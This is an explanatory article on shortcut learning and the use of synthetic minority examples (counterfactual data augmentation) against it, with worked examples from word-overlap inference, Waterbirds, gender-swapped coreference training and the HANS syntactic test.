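# Synthetic minority examples as a remedy for shortcut learning: counterfactual data generation and its limits

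## What are shortcuts, and why would new minority examples weaken them?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to rely on cues that predict the right answer in most of their training data but have nothing to do with the task. A network meant to recognise birds may rely on the water behind them, and one meant to compare the meanings of two sentences may rely on the words they share. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to answer factual questions with a search tool and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions in training contained a fixed text cue, and when the researchers appended that cue to a mathematics question, the agents called the search tool.

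Some remedies change the training procedure. Others change the training data by adding examples, made by people or programs, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. When the new examples are edited copies of old ones, the technique is called counterfactual data augmentation.

### Why average loss favours a shortcut

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a pair of sentences, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier f that minimises the average loss over n labelled examples:

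J(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label and ℓ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Every example has the same weight, so a kind of input that makes up 5% of the data supplies 5% of the terms.

Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, provides a simple example. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs with high word overlap, meaning that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Of these, 950 are entailments, such as "The banker near the judge saw the actor" followed by "The banker saw the actor". The other 50 are non-entailments, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors". The rule "overlap means entailment" is right for 95% of these pairs, but it is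 a shortcut because the label actually depends on who did what to whom (the core feature).

A classifier that uses only overlap minimizes its loss by giving entailment a probability of 0.95 on every pair. Its average cross-entropy is then about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that gives both labels even odds. The shortcut therefore removes about 71% of the loss, and learning grammar from these pairs can reduce it by at most the remaining 0.20.

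Real data show a similar imbalance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that among high-overlap pairs in MNLI, a large crowd-written inference dataset, 2,158 fit the overlap rule and 261 break it. For the narrower rule that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, the counts were 1,274 and 72, or about 95 to 5. The 261 exceptions are also weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A network can handle these with a second crude rule about negation and still ignore word order. On test pairs that break the rules, the four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI scored below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%.

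Learning the shortcut first can also keep a network from learning the intended feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on examples whose correct label depends on whether two input bits differ. A third bit agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, their loss produces very little gradient, so learning slows and the two-bit feature stays suppressed. In the extreme case, where λ shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and to zero on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the two-bit rule without the shortcut.

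At λ = ½ the third bit carries no information, so the problem reduces to the two-bit one, which such networks do learn. Synthetic minority examples raise λ, which is the basic theoretical reason to add them. It is less clear how far λ must rise. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the right rule, and it seems to keep the shortcut as well.

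### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out a vocabulary that much later work shares. A group is the set of examples with a given label and a given value of the shortcut attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, has four:

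| Label | Land background | Water background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird | 3,498 (majority) | 184 (minority) |
| Waterbird | 56 (minority) | 1,057 (majority) |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table seems to swap the bird and background names, so the arrangement here follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land. An example is in the majority if the shortcut points to the right label and in the minority if it does not. Background alone gives the right answer for 4,555 of the 4,795 images, again 95%.

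Average accuracy hides failures in small groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Using ERM with standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities and the rare group is blond men, they obtained 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly, including the minority ones, so the failure was in generalisation. Worst-group accuracy can fall further when the correlation is stronger, as in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where classifiers were close to perfect on majority groups and close to 0% on the worst one.

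These baseline scores depend heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA with plain ERM, after choosing the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the ERM score fell by 15.6 points across their four benchmarks. A remedy can therefore look much better or worse depending on how carefully the ERM model it is compared with was tuned.

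### Filling the sparse cells

Adding 900 synthetic pairs to the 1,000, all with high overlap and none an entailment, gives 950 pairs of each label. The rule "overlap means entailment" is then right only half the time. A classifier that uses only overlap can no longer get its loss below 0.69, the loss from giving each label a probability of one half, so any improvement has to come from some other feature.

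That other feature could be any pattern the generator imposes on the 900 new pairs, such as a recurring word or construction. If the pattern is absent from the original data, a rule that predicts non-entailment when the pattern is present and entailment otherwise is right on 1,850 of the 1,900 pairs, or 97.4%. This is higher than the old shortcut's accuracy on the original data. Joshi and He (2021) give a simple example in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If an editor turns every entailment into a non-entailment by inserting a negation word, the model will rely on negation alone.

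Edited copies limit this risk to some extent, because most of each new example comes from real data. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish edits by what they alter. An attribute swap changes the shortcut attribute and keeps the label, such as by turning "he" into "she" or rewriting a medical record in another hospital's style without changing the diagnosis. A label-flipping edit changes the core feature, and therefore the label, and is meant to leave the shortcut in place. In Joshi and He's example, the premise describes two children eating a pizza. Changing the hypothesis from the children "are eating something" to "are drinking something" turns an entailment into a contradiction while keeping nearly every word. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) applies both kinds of edit to images, altering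 either the foreground object, which changes the label, or only the background, which does not.

In the Waterbirds table, an attribute swap moves an image to the other column by changing its background, for example by turning a landbird on land into a landbird on water. A label-flipping edit moves the same image to the other row by replacing the landbird with a waterbird and keeping the land background. If an ideal editor made one such copy of every image and added the copies to the originals, the counts would be as follows.

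| Group | Original | Plus attribute swaps | Plus label-flipping edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,682 | 3,554 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,682 | 1,241 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1,113 | 3,554 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,113 | 1,241 |

Either way, the background no longer predicts the bird. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe the copies as a second dataset with roughly the opposite bias, so that the two biases cancel. With perfect edits, the mutual information between shortcut and label, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, falls to zero. Attribute swaps leave waterbirds at 23% of the data, whereas label-flipping edits make the two labels equally common but leave land as the more common background.

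Swapping an attribute requires knowing which attribute is the shortcut, whereas a label-flipping edit requires only an understanding of the task. Joshi and He use a linear model to show why label-flipping edits can work against shortcuts that nobody has identified. Their ideal edit shifts the core features to the average of the opposite class and leaves everything else unchanged. Each unedited feature then occurs equally with both labels, so least-squares regression gives it zero weight. Core features that the editor fails to change also get zero weight.

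### Oversampling and reweighting

An easier way to balance the groups is to reuse the existing minority examples. Oversampling repeats them. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data, so every group contributes equally to the total. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. In theory, this breaks the correlation as thoroughly as editing images would. But it adds no new images, so the model still has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land to learn from.

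Large networks can memorise minority examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image and text classifiers with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights mattered early in training, but for most ratios their effect vanished by the end, as the networks learned to classify the whole training set correctly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to cross-entropy and similar losses rather than to network size, and show that losses with a heavier tail restore the effect of the weights.

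With the standard loss, larger networks seem to perform worse on their worst group. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. The researchers attribute this to large models tending towards solutions that require little memorisation, such as using the shortcut for the majority and memorising a few exceptions.

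New examples should therefore have an advantage over repeated ones, because they are harder to memorise. Matching the size of the largest group would take 3,442 more pictures of waterbirds on land, and 3,442 different pictures would be much harder for a network to memorise than 56 pictures repeated many times. A simulation in the same paper supports this idea. When 10% of the 3,000 training points were minority examples, large models did far worse on the worst group than small ones. When half the points were minority examples, all of them distinct, large models did better on that group than every small one.

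Unlike a generator's output, however, those simulated points came from the true distribution. In *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive how this difference affects the excess error when synthetic examples are added to the small groups in a training set. One part of the excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the largest group's size. Another part depends on how much the synthetic examples differ from real ones, and more real data reduces it only if the data also improves the generator.

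Simple methods are also hard to beat. Idrissi and colleagues cut every Waterbirds group down to 56 images, discarding over 95% of the data, and reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 87.6% for reweighting and 85.5% for ERM.

### The representation and the classification layer

A neural network classifier can be split into two parts. The encoder, which contains nearly all of the layers, turns an input into a vector of numbers, the representation, and the classification layer, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM networks represent both the object and its background, even on data with a strong shortcut. They therefore froze the representation and retrained only the classification layer on a small dataset with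 equal groups, a procedure known as last-layer retraining. If a network no longer labels every image with water "waterbird", its representation may have lost the background, or its classification layer may only give the background less weight, and accuracy alone cannot show which. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, assert that existing remedies mainly improve the classification layer. They count synthetic minority examples among these remedies, citing Zhao and colleagues (2018) on gender and Min and colleagues (2020) on word order. They base the claim on Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, who compared ERM with reweighting and with training on the worst group's loss. None of those methods adds new examples, so the claim about synthetic data needs separate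 evidence.

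## What does swapping gendered words do to a coreference system?

Coreference resolution means working out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", a system should link "she" to "the secretary" because people correct those who make mistakes. The pronoun's gender has no bearing on the answer, but a system that uses it as a shortcut will often be right because most secretaries are women. The shortcut fails when the secretary is a man.

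Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, measured how much three coreference systems relied on this shortcut. They then retrained two of the systems on the original training text plus a copy with male and female words swapped.

### An unbalanced corpus and a balanced test

The training text was OntoNotes 5.0, a standard corpus for the task. Over 80% of the entities that gendered pronouns refer to in OntoNotes are male. Male mentions are also more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title, so the corpus contains few examples of women with occupations.

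To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. They based the stereotype for each occupation on US labour statistics, in which women make up 90% of nurses, for example, and 4% of construction workers. Every sentence mentions two occupations and has a version with a male pronoun and a version with a female one. A version is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun's gender matches the majority in the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it does not. The pro-stereotypical versions serve as majority examples and the anti-stereotypical versions as minority examples.

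| | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake. | The developer corrected the secretary because he made a mistake. |
| Type 2 | The lawyer called the receptionist and then thanked her for the message. | The lawyer called the receptionist and then thanked him for the message. |

The Type 1 pair comes from WinoBias, and the Type 2 pair is an illustration based on its template. Resolving the pronoun in a Type 1 sentence requires knowledge of the world, such as who corrects whom. In a Type 2 sentence, syntax is enough, because English would require "himself" or "herself" if the lawyer were being thanked.

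The systems' scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine precision (the share of predicted links that are right) with recall (the share of right links that the system finds). On average, the three systems scored 21.1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. A system of hand-written rules, which isn't trained on OntoNotes, had the largest gap on Type 1 sentences, at 39.2 points. Systems of this kind use lists of how often a noun phrase occurs in male and female contexts, compiled from large collections of text. A system can therefore pick up a shortcut from an outside resource as well as from its training data.

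### Swapping a sentence

The procedure first uses an automatic name finder to replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout a document. Otherwise, if "his" became "her" in "John went to his house", "her" would have to refer to John.

To build a dictionary of gendered words, the researchers then showed phrases from the OntoNotes development set to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers marked each phrase as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. The researchers compared the original and rewritten phrases word by word to get rules such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". Where the workers had changed one word in several ways, the researchers kept the most frequent change. The exception was "her", which becomes "him" as an object and "his" as a possessive, so they used a part-of-speech tag to choose between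 the two.

Applied to a made-up sentence, the steps look like this:

| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The nurse said John had thanked her for calling his sister. |
| Replace names | The nurse said E1 had thanked her for calling his sister. |
| Apply the dictionary | The nurse said E1 had thanked him for calling her brother. |

The correct coreference links stay the same in the copy. In the original, "her" refers to the nurse and "his" to John; in the copy, "him" refers to the nurse and "her" to E1. This attribute swap produces a minority example, a male nurse, without anyone writing one. The system is then trained on both versions of the corpus. If the dictionary is complete, every occupation appears equally often with male and female pronouns in the combined text.

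### Results with and without each step

Zhao and colleagues added the steps one at a time. The neural system's F1 scores on Type 1 development sentences were as follows.

| Training | Pro | Anti | Average | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untreated | 76.0 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Anonymised names | 73.5 | 51.2 | 62.6 | 21.3 |
| Anonymised, debiased embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 7.9 |
| Anonymised, swapped copies | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 5.9 |
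| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 1.1 |

(The second row seems to contain a misprint in the original, since its two scores differ by 22.3.) Swapped copies account for most of the improvement, but on their own they leave a statistically significant gap of 5.9 points. The remaining gap is related to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the system's input. These vectors are learned from other, much larger collections of text, so editing OntoNotes does not change them, and "man" is closer to "programmer" in them than "woman" is. The researchers replaced them with vectors from which an earlier method had removed the gender component. The gap shrank to a size that could be due to chance only when both remedies were used.

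Average F1 hardly changed. The pro-stereotypical score fell from 76.0 to 63.9, while the anti-stereotypical score rose from 49.4 to 62.8. A rough calculation, treating the scores as accuracies, suggests why. Suppose the untreated system went by gender alone in 26.6% of the sentences. It would get all of those right in the pro-stereotypical version and all of them wrong in the anti-stereotypical one, which would produce the original 26.6-point gap. If it instead guessed between the two occupations in those sentences, it would be right half the time, and both scores would be 62.7, very close to the treated system's scores. The treated system seems to have lost the shortcut without getting any better at working out who made the mistake, which is unsurprising because a copy with different pronouns contains no new information about mistakes or corrections.

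On the Type 1 test sentences, the full treatment cut the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores from 27.2 points to 2.1 and left the average at 61.3. On the Type 2 test sentences, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 0.4, but mostly because the pro-stereotypical score dropped from 88.6 to 78.4, while the anti-stereotypical score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0. The average therefore fell from 82.9 to 78.2, a loss that had not appeared on the development sentences. The other retrained system, an older one with hand-designed features, instead raised its Type 2 average from 63.1 to 69.7, almost entirely through better anti-stereotypical scores. Each system ran only once on the test set, so some of these differences may be noise.

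Swap training only slightly reduced performance on ordinary text. F1 on the OntoNotes test set fell from 67.2 to 66.5, and the development scores suggest that anonymising the names caused most of the drop. One reason the drop was so small is that the neural system already made little use of gender on such text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development set and tested a neural system without swap training, its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Ordinary documents usually offer other clues to what a pronoun refers to. WinoBias removes most of these clues, so its gaps measure behaviour on hard cases and are much larger than the difference a user would notice on news articles.

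### The trouble with names

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at the same remedy and named it counterfactual data augmentation. They measured bias as the difference between the scores a model gives "he" and "she" as references to the same occupation, in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late". For the neural system Zhao and colleagues used, augmentation reduced this measure from 3.00 to 1.03, and debiased embeddings reduced it further to 0.51. F1 on OntoNotes stayed at about 67 throughout.

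Lu and colleagues also tested a second system, which keeps adjusting its word embeddings during training, and found that more correction was not always better. Swapped copies alone cut its bias from 2.95 to 0.93. When they also debiased the embeddings both before and after training, the bias rose again to 2.89, this time in favour of women.

Lu and colleagues did not anonymise names. To avoid producing phrases such as "King Elizabeth", they left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. This exception seems to make augmentation less effective at reducing bias. In a small language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, augmentation with the exception reduced bias by 46%, whereas swapping every gendered word reduced it by 85%. The model's ability to predict unseen text hardly changed in either case.

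Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that the exception can even strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom and continues "He is a successful and powerful executive", the rule leaves "he" as it is. The augmented corpus then contains the sentence twice, which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive". Anonymising the names avoids this, but makes the training text differ from the text the system processes in use. Real documents contain names, as *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes, and the names still correlate with gender.

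Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent male and 2,500 most frequent female first names from US Social Security records and paired them using an algorithm that matches both frequency and how strongly each name indicates gender. If John were paired with Taylor, a name that men and women share, the swap would often fail to change the gender. Pairing James with the much rarer Sybil would make Sybil a new marker of male contexts, because most of its occurrences would now come from sentences about James. They also use a name finder to distinguish people called Rose or Mark from the ordinary words "rose" and "mark".

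They also replaced duplication with substitution, which swaps the gendered words in each document with probability one half and keeps only one version. Duplicated text has unnatural statistics, since almost every word occurs an even number of times. Substitution avoids this and does not double the size of the corpus.

This test used word embeddings trained on news text and Wikipedia, not a coreference system. With paired names, clustering by gender fell by an average of 49% among words that had carried a strong gender association. But a classifier could still recover the old associations of such words from the Wikipedia embeddings with 88.9% accuracy. Orgad and colleagues later looked for similar traces inside models trained on gender-swapped data.

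### Words that cannot change alone

Making a list of word pairs to swap requires deciding which words are gendered. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although English speakers now use it for anyone. Strict male-female pairs also leave out people who are neither men nor women.

Gender can be relevant to the task, in which case swapping it changes more than a shortcut. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) uses gender swaps to test how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients. It changes each patient's gender and name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and history. It had to exclude pregnancies and complaints involving the prostate, testicles, ovaries or cervix, because the swapped cases would make no clinical sense. Training a model on such cases would teach it false medical information.

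Swapping a gendered word in English leaves most other words unchanged. In Spanish, the article and adjective may have to change too, as when "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) automates these changes in four steps. A parser works out the grammatical relations in the sentence, the program changes the gender of one noun, a probabilistic model infers which other words must now agree with it, and an inflection model produces the new forms. Excluding the noun changed directly, about 90% of the forms were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

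The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases such as "the good engineer". Their method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Swapping single words reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages and damaged the grammar. After this swapping, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

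Even the more careful method misses some words. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because it has no information that both nouns describe the same person. Coreference resolution, the task that gender swapping was meant to improve, would provide that information.

### Richer embeddings and a test without gendered words

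The original experiment used embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector. Zhao, Wang and colleagues repeated it in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) with ELMo, a language model whose vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. ELMo's training text contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Adding ELMo to a coreference system raised F1 on OntoNotes from 67.7 to 72.7, but the Type 1 gap was slightly larger than before, at 29.6 points.

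Gender-swapped training text, together with debiased fixed embeddings, reduced the gap to 1.0 point. The average rose slightly, from 64.3 to 65.4, and F1 on OntoNotes fell to 71.0. The researchers swapped only the coreference training data, not the much larger corpus used to train ELMo, so the system could apparently learn to ignore gender information that its inputs still contained. They also tried averaging ELMo's vectors for each test sentence with those for its gender-swapped version, which requires no retraining. Combined with debiased fixed embeddings, this left a gap of 11.1 points on Type 1 but only 1.1 on Type 2, where syntax provides a strong alternative cue.

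A stereotype can also operate without any gendered word. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, uses sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". The correct answer is always the second person mentioned. A model may find it more easily when that person is the nurse, because both "nurse" and "beautiful" have associations with women. The gaps between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, in F1 points for WinoBias and percentage points of accuracy for the new test, were these:

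| Treatment | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Swapped copies | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Debiased embeddings | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| Both | 2.1 | 27.0 |

The combination that nearly closes the WinoBias gap produces the largest gap on SoWinoBias. Swapped copies alone reduce both gaps, so they can't be the only cause. Combined with a different kind of debiased embedding, they cut the SoWinoBias gap to 2.4 points, while the WinoBias gap was 7.0 points in the anti-stereotypical direction. The two remedies interact in ways that are hard to predict, and a small gap on WinoBias is weak evidence that a model has stopped using gender stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2018 that their test can reveal a bias but can't be used to prove that there is none.

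### Gender swapping in large language models

Large language models can resolve pronouns without a dedicated training set, but they show much the same stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral associated occupations with the same genders as WinoBias does, and that different ways of prompting almost never reversed these associations. WinoBias scores have become harder to interpret because the test may be in the models' training data, a concern raised in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025).

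When there is no separate coreference corpus to edit, researchers have to change the language model's training text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained models on the last 7% or 21% of their training text after changing most masculine pronouns in it to feminine ones. For models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), these shares are roughly 21 and 63 billion tokens. Bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. They changed pronouns in only one direction, so the edit counteracts the earlier imbalance with an opposite one instead of pairing each sentence with a gender-swapped copy.

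In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made narrower edits. They searched a portion of the training text for documents that mention stereotyped professions, swapped the pronouns in those documents, and repeated that portion of training from a saved copy of the model. The swaps narrowed the gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical coreference, but some bias remained. Pronouns that occur in the same document as a profession are evidently only one source of the bias, and searching for professions does not find the others.

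Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, takes less computation but can damage the model's general language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on gender-swapped news commentary. For GPT-2, the share of test items on which the model chose a stereotypical over an anti-stereotypical continuation fell from 63.2% to 57.3%, where 50% would mean no bias. The share on which it chose a meaningful over a meaningless continuation also fell, from 77.5% to 69.6%. The researchers attribute the damage to the unnatural text that word swapping produces. They had a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and discarded the 30% of rewrites about which the smaller model was most uncertain. This raised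 the share of meaningful choices back to 75.3% and reduced the share of stereotypical choices slightly further, to 56.1%.

However, part of the damage may come from the fine-tuning itself. The untreated GPT-2 had no extra training, so a fairer comparison would include a copy fine-tuned on the same commentary without swaps. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on three practical tasks and measured gender bias there, rewritten sentences did only about as well as plain swaps.

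Equal numbers of male and female words in the fine-tuning data may not be enough to make a model's output neutral. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data, through the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers asked each version for a story about a person with a given occupation and level of education. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, each stage raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. Yet the data for the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male, which is too small a surplus to explain the shift. Swapping the gendered words in that data would remove the surplus but probably leave most of the shift.

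## How can a few hundred rewritten sentences weaken a word-overlap shortcut?

In natural language inference, models often ignore word order even when it should change the answer. "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer" contain the same words, and after standard training, BERT (a language model Google released in 2018) usually concludes that the first entails the second. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, corrected much of this error by adding 405 rewritten sentence pairs to a training set of several hundred thousand. They also used the experiment to ask whether BERT lacks the necessary grammar or has it but fails to apply it.

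### MNLI and the HANS test

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the other two). Crowd workers read each premise and wrote the hypotheses. Reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write an entailed sentence, which may be how the shortcut got into the data. Few high-overlap pairs break the shortcut, and most of those are contradictions. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted only 69 neutral ones. Swapping a subject and an object usually gives a neutral pair, so MNLI has very few examples that could teach a model about such swaps.

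McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one before it.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | A pair on which the heuristic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor"; "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced"; "The actor danced" |
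| Constituent | Any complete unit of its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran"; "The artist slept" |

HANS has ten templates for each of three heuristics, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, producing 30,000 sentence pairs. Nearly every noun in the vocabulary makes sense as the subject or object of nearly every verb, so a model can't reject a sentence with its subject and object swapped merely because it sounds odd. The only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", so a prediction of either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

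Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels, which suggests that they weren't using the heuristics. After training on MNLI, BERT was almost always right when the answer was entailment but scored 0% on subject-object swaps.

### Training on the test's own templates

McCoy and colleagues then retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates, none of which occurred in HANS itself. Three models did very well on HANS. The fourth still failed where word order decides the answer, because it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, and new examples can't teach a model to use information it can't represent. That model's accuracy on MNLI also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

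The successful models might have memorised thirty sentence patterns and the label that goes with each. To check, the researchers withheld some templates from the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on withheld sentences that began with an adverb, distinguishing "certainly" from "probably". On withheld passives that were entailments, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" followed by "The actor advised the lawyer", it scored 0%. The added data still contained passives that were not entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from it, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

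A further test used another group's dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. BERT improved dramatically on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so some of what BERT learned seems to depend on length.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, offer a more general way to interpret such experiments. They train an existing model further on a small number of examples from a challenge test, then measure its accuracy on both the original task and the challenge. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked examples of that kind. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If accuracy on the original task falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has misleading patterns that the other lacks.

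One challenge test adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces their overlap with the premise. For one model, training on 100 of these examples closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the model got worse at the original task. It probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules give the right answer on over 80% of the numerical test. For instance, the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear in 35% of the examples, and 95% of those are labeled "neutral".

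A model trained on examples similar to those in a challenge test can therefore improve greatly on the test without learning the skill it is supposed to measure. A more informative experiment would add examples of one grammatical construction to the training data and test the model on other constructions.

### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min and colleagues ran this kind of experiment. BERT first learns to predict missing words in a large collection of text (pretraining), and further training on MNLI then adapts it to inference (fine-tuning). The failure on HANS could originate in either stage.

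The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pretraining has not given BERT the syntactic information it needs. BERT would then have to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference. This would take many examples, and learning about one construction would help little with the others.

Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already extracts the relevant syntax, but MNLI has too few examples showing that syntax matters for inference. A few examples of one construction should then be enough, and accuracy should improve on other constructions too. Both hypotheses could be true, each for different parts of grammar.

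Some evidence already pointed to a missed connection. McCoy and colleagues note that the same version of BERT does well at choosing verb forms that agree with the subject, which requires telling the subject from the object. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text, had removed this ability.

### Making the examples by rule

Min and colleagues used the grammatical analyses that come with MNLI to find sentences whose subject and object are both full noun phrases, such as "The committee praised the architect". They skipped sentences whose main verb was "be" or "have", and left out transcribed telephone calls because the analyses were less reliable there. A program then either swapped the subject and object (inversion) or turned the active sentence into a passive one (passivisation).

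The researchers tried two variants of each transformation. The original-premise variant keeps the MNLI premise and changes only the hypothesis. The transformed-hypothesis variant discards the premise and pairs the hypothesis with a transformed copy of itself. In the example below, the original premise is "The committee was full of praise for the architect" and the original hypothesis is "The committee praised the architect".

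| Edit and variant | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | The committee was full of praise for the architect. | The architect praised the committee. | Non-entailment |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | The committee praised the architect. | The architect praised the committee. | Non-entailment |
| Passivisation, original premise | The committee was full of praise for the architect. | The architect was praised by the committee. | Entailment |
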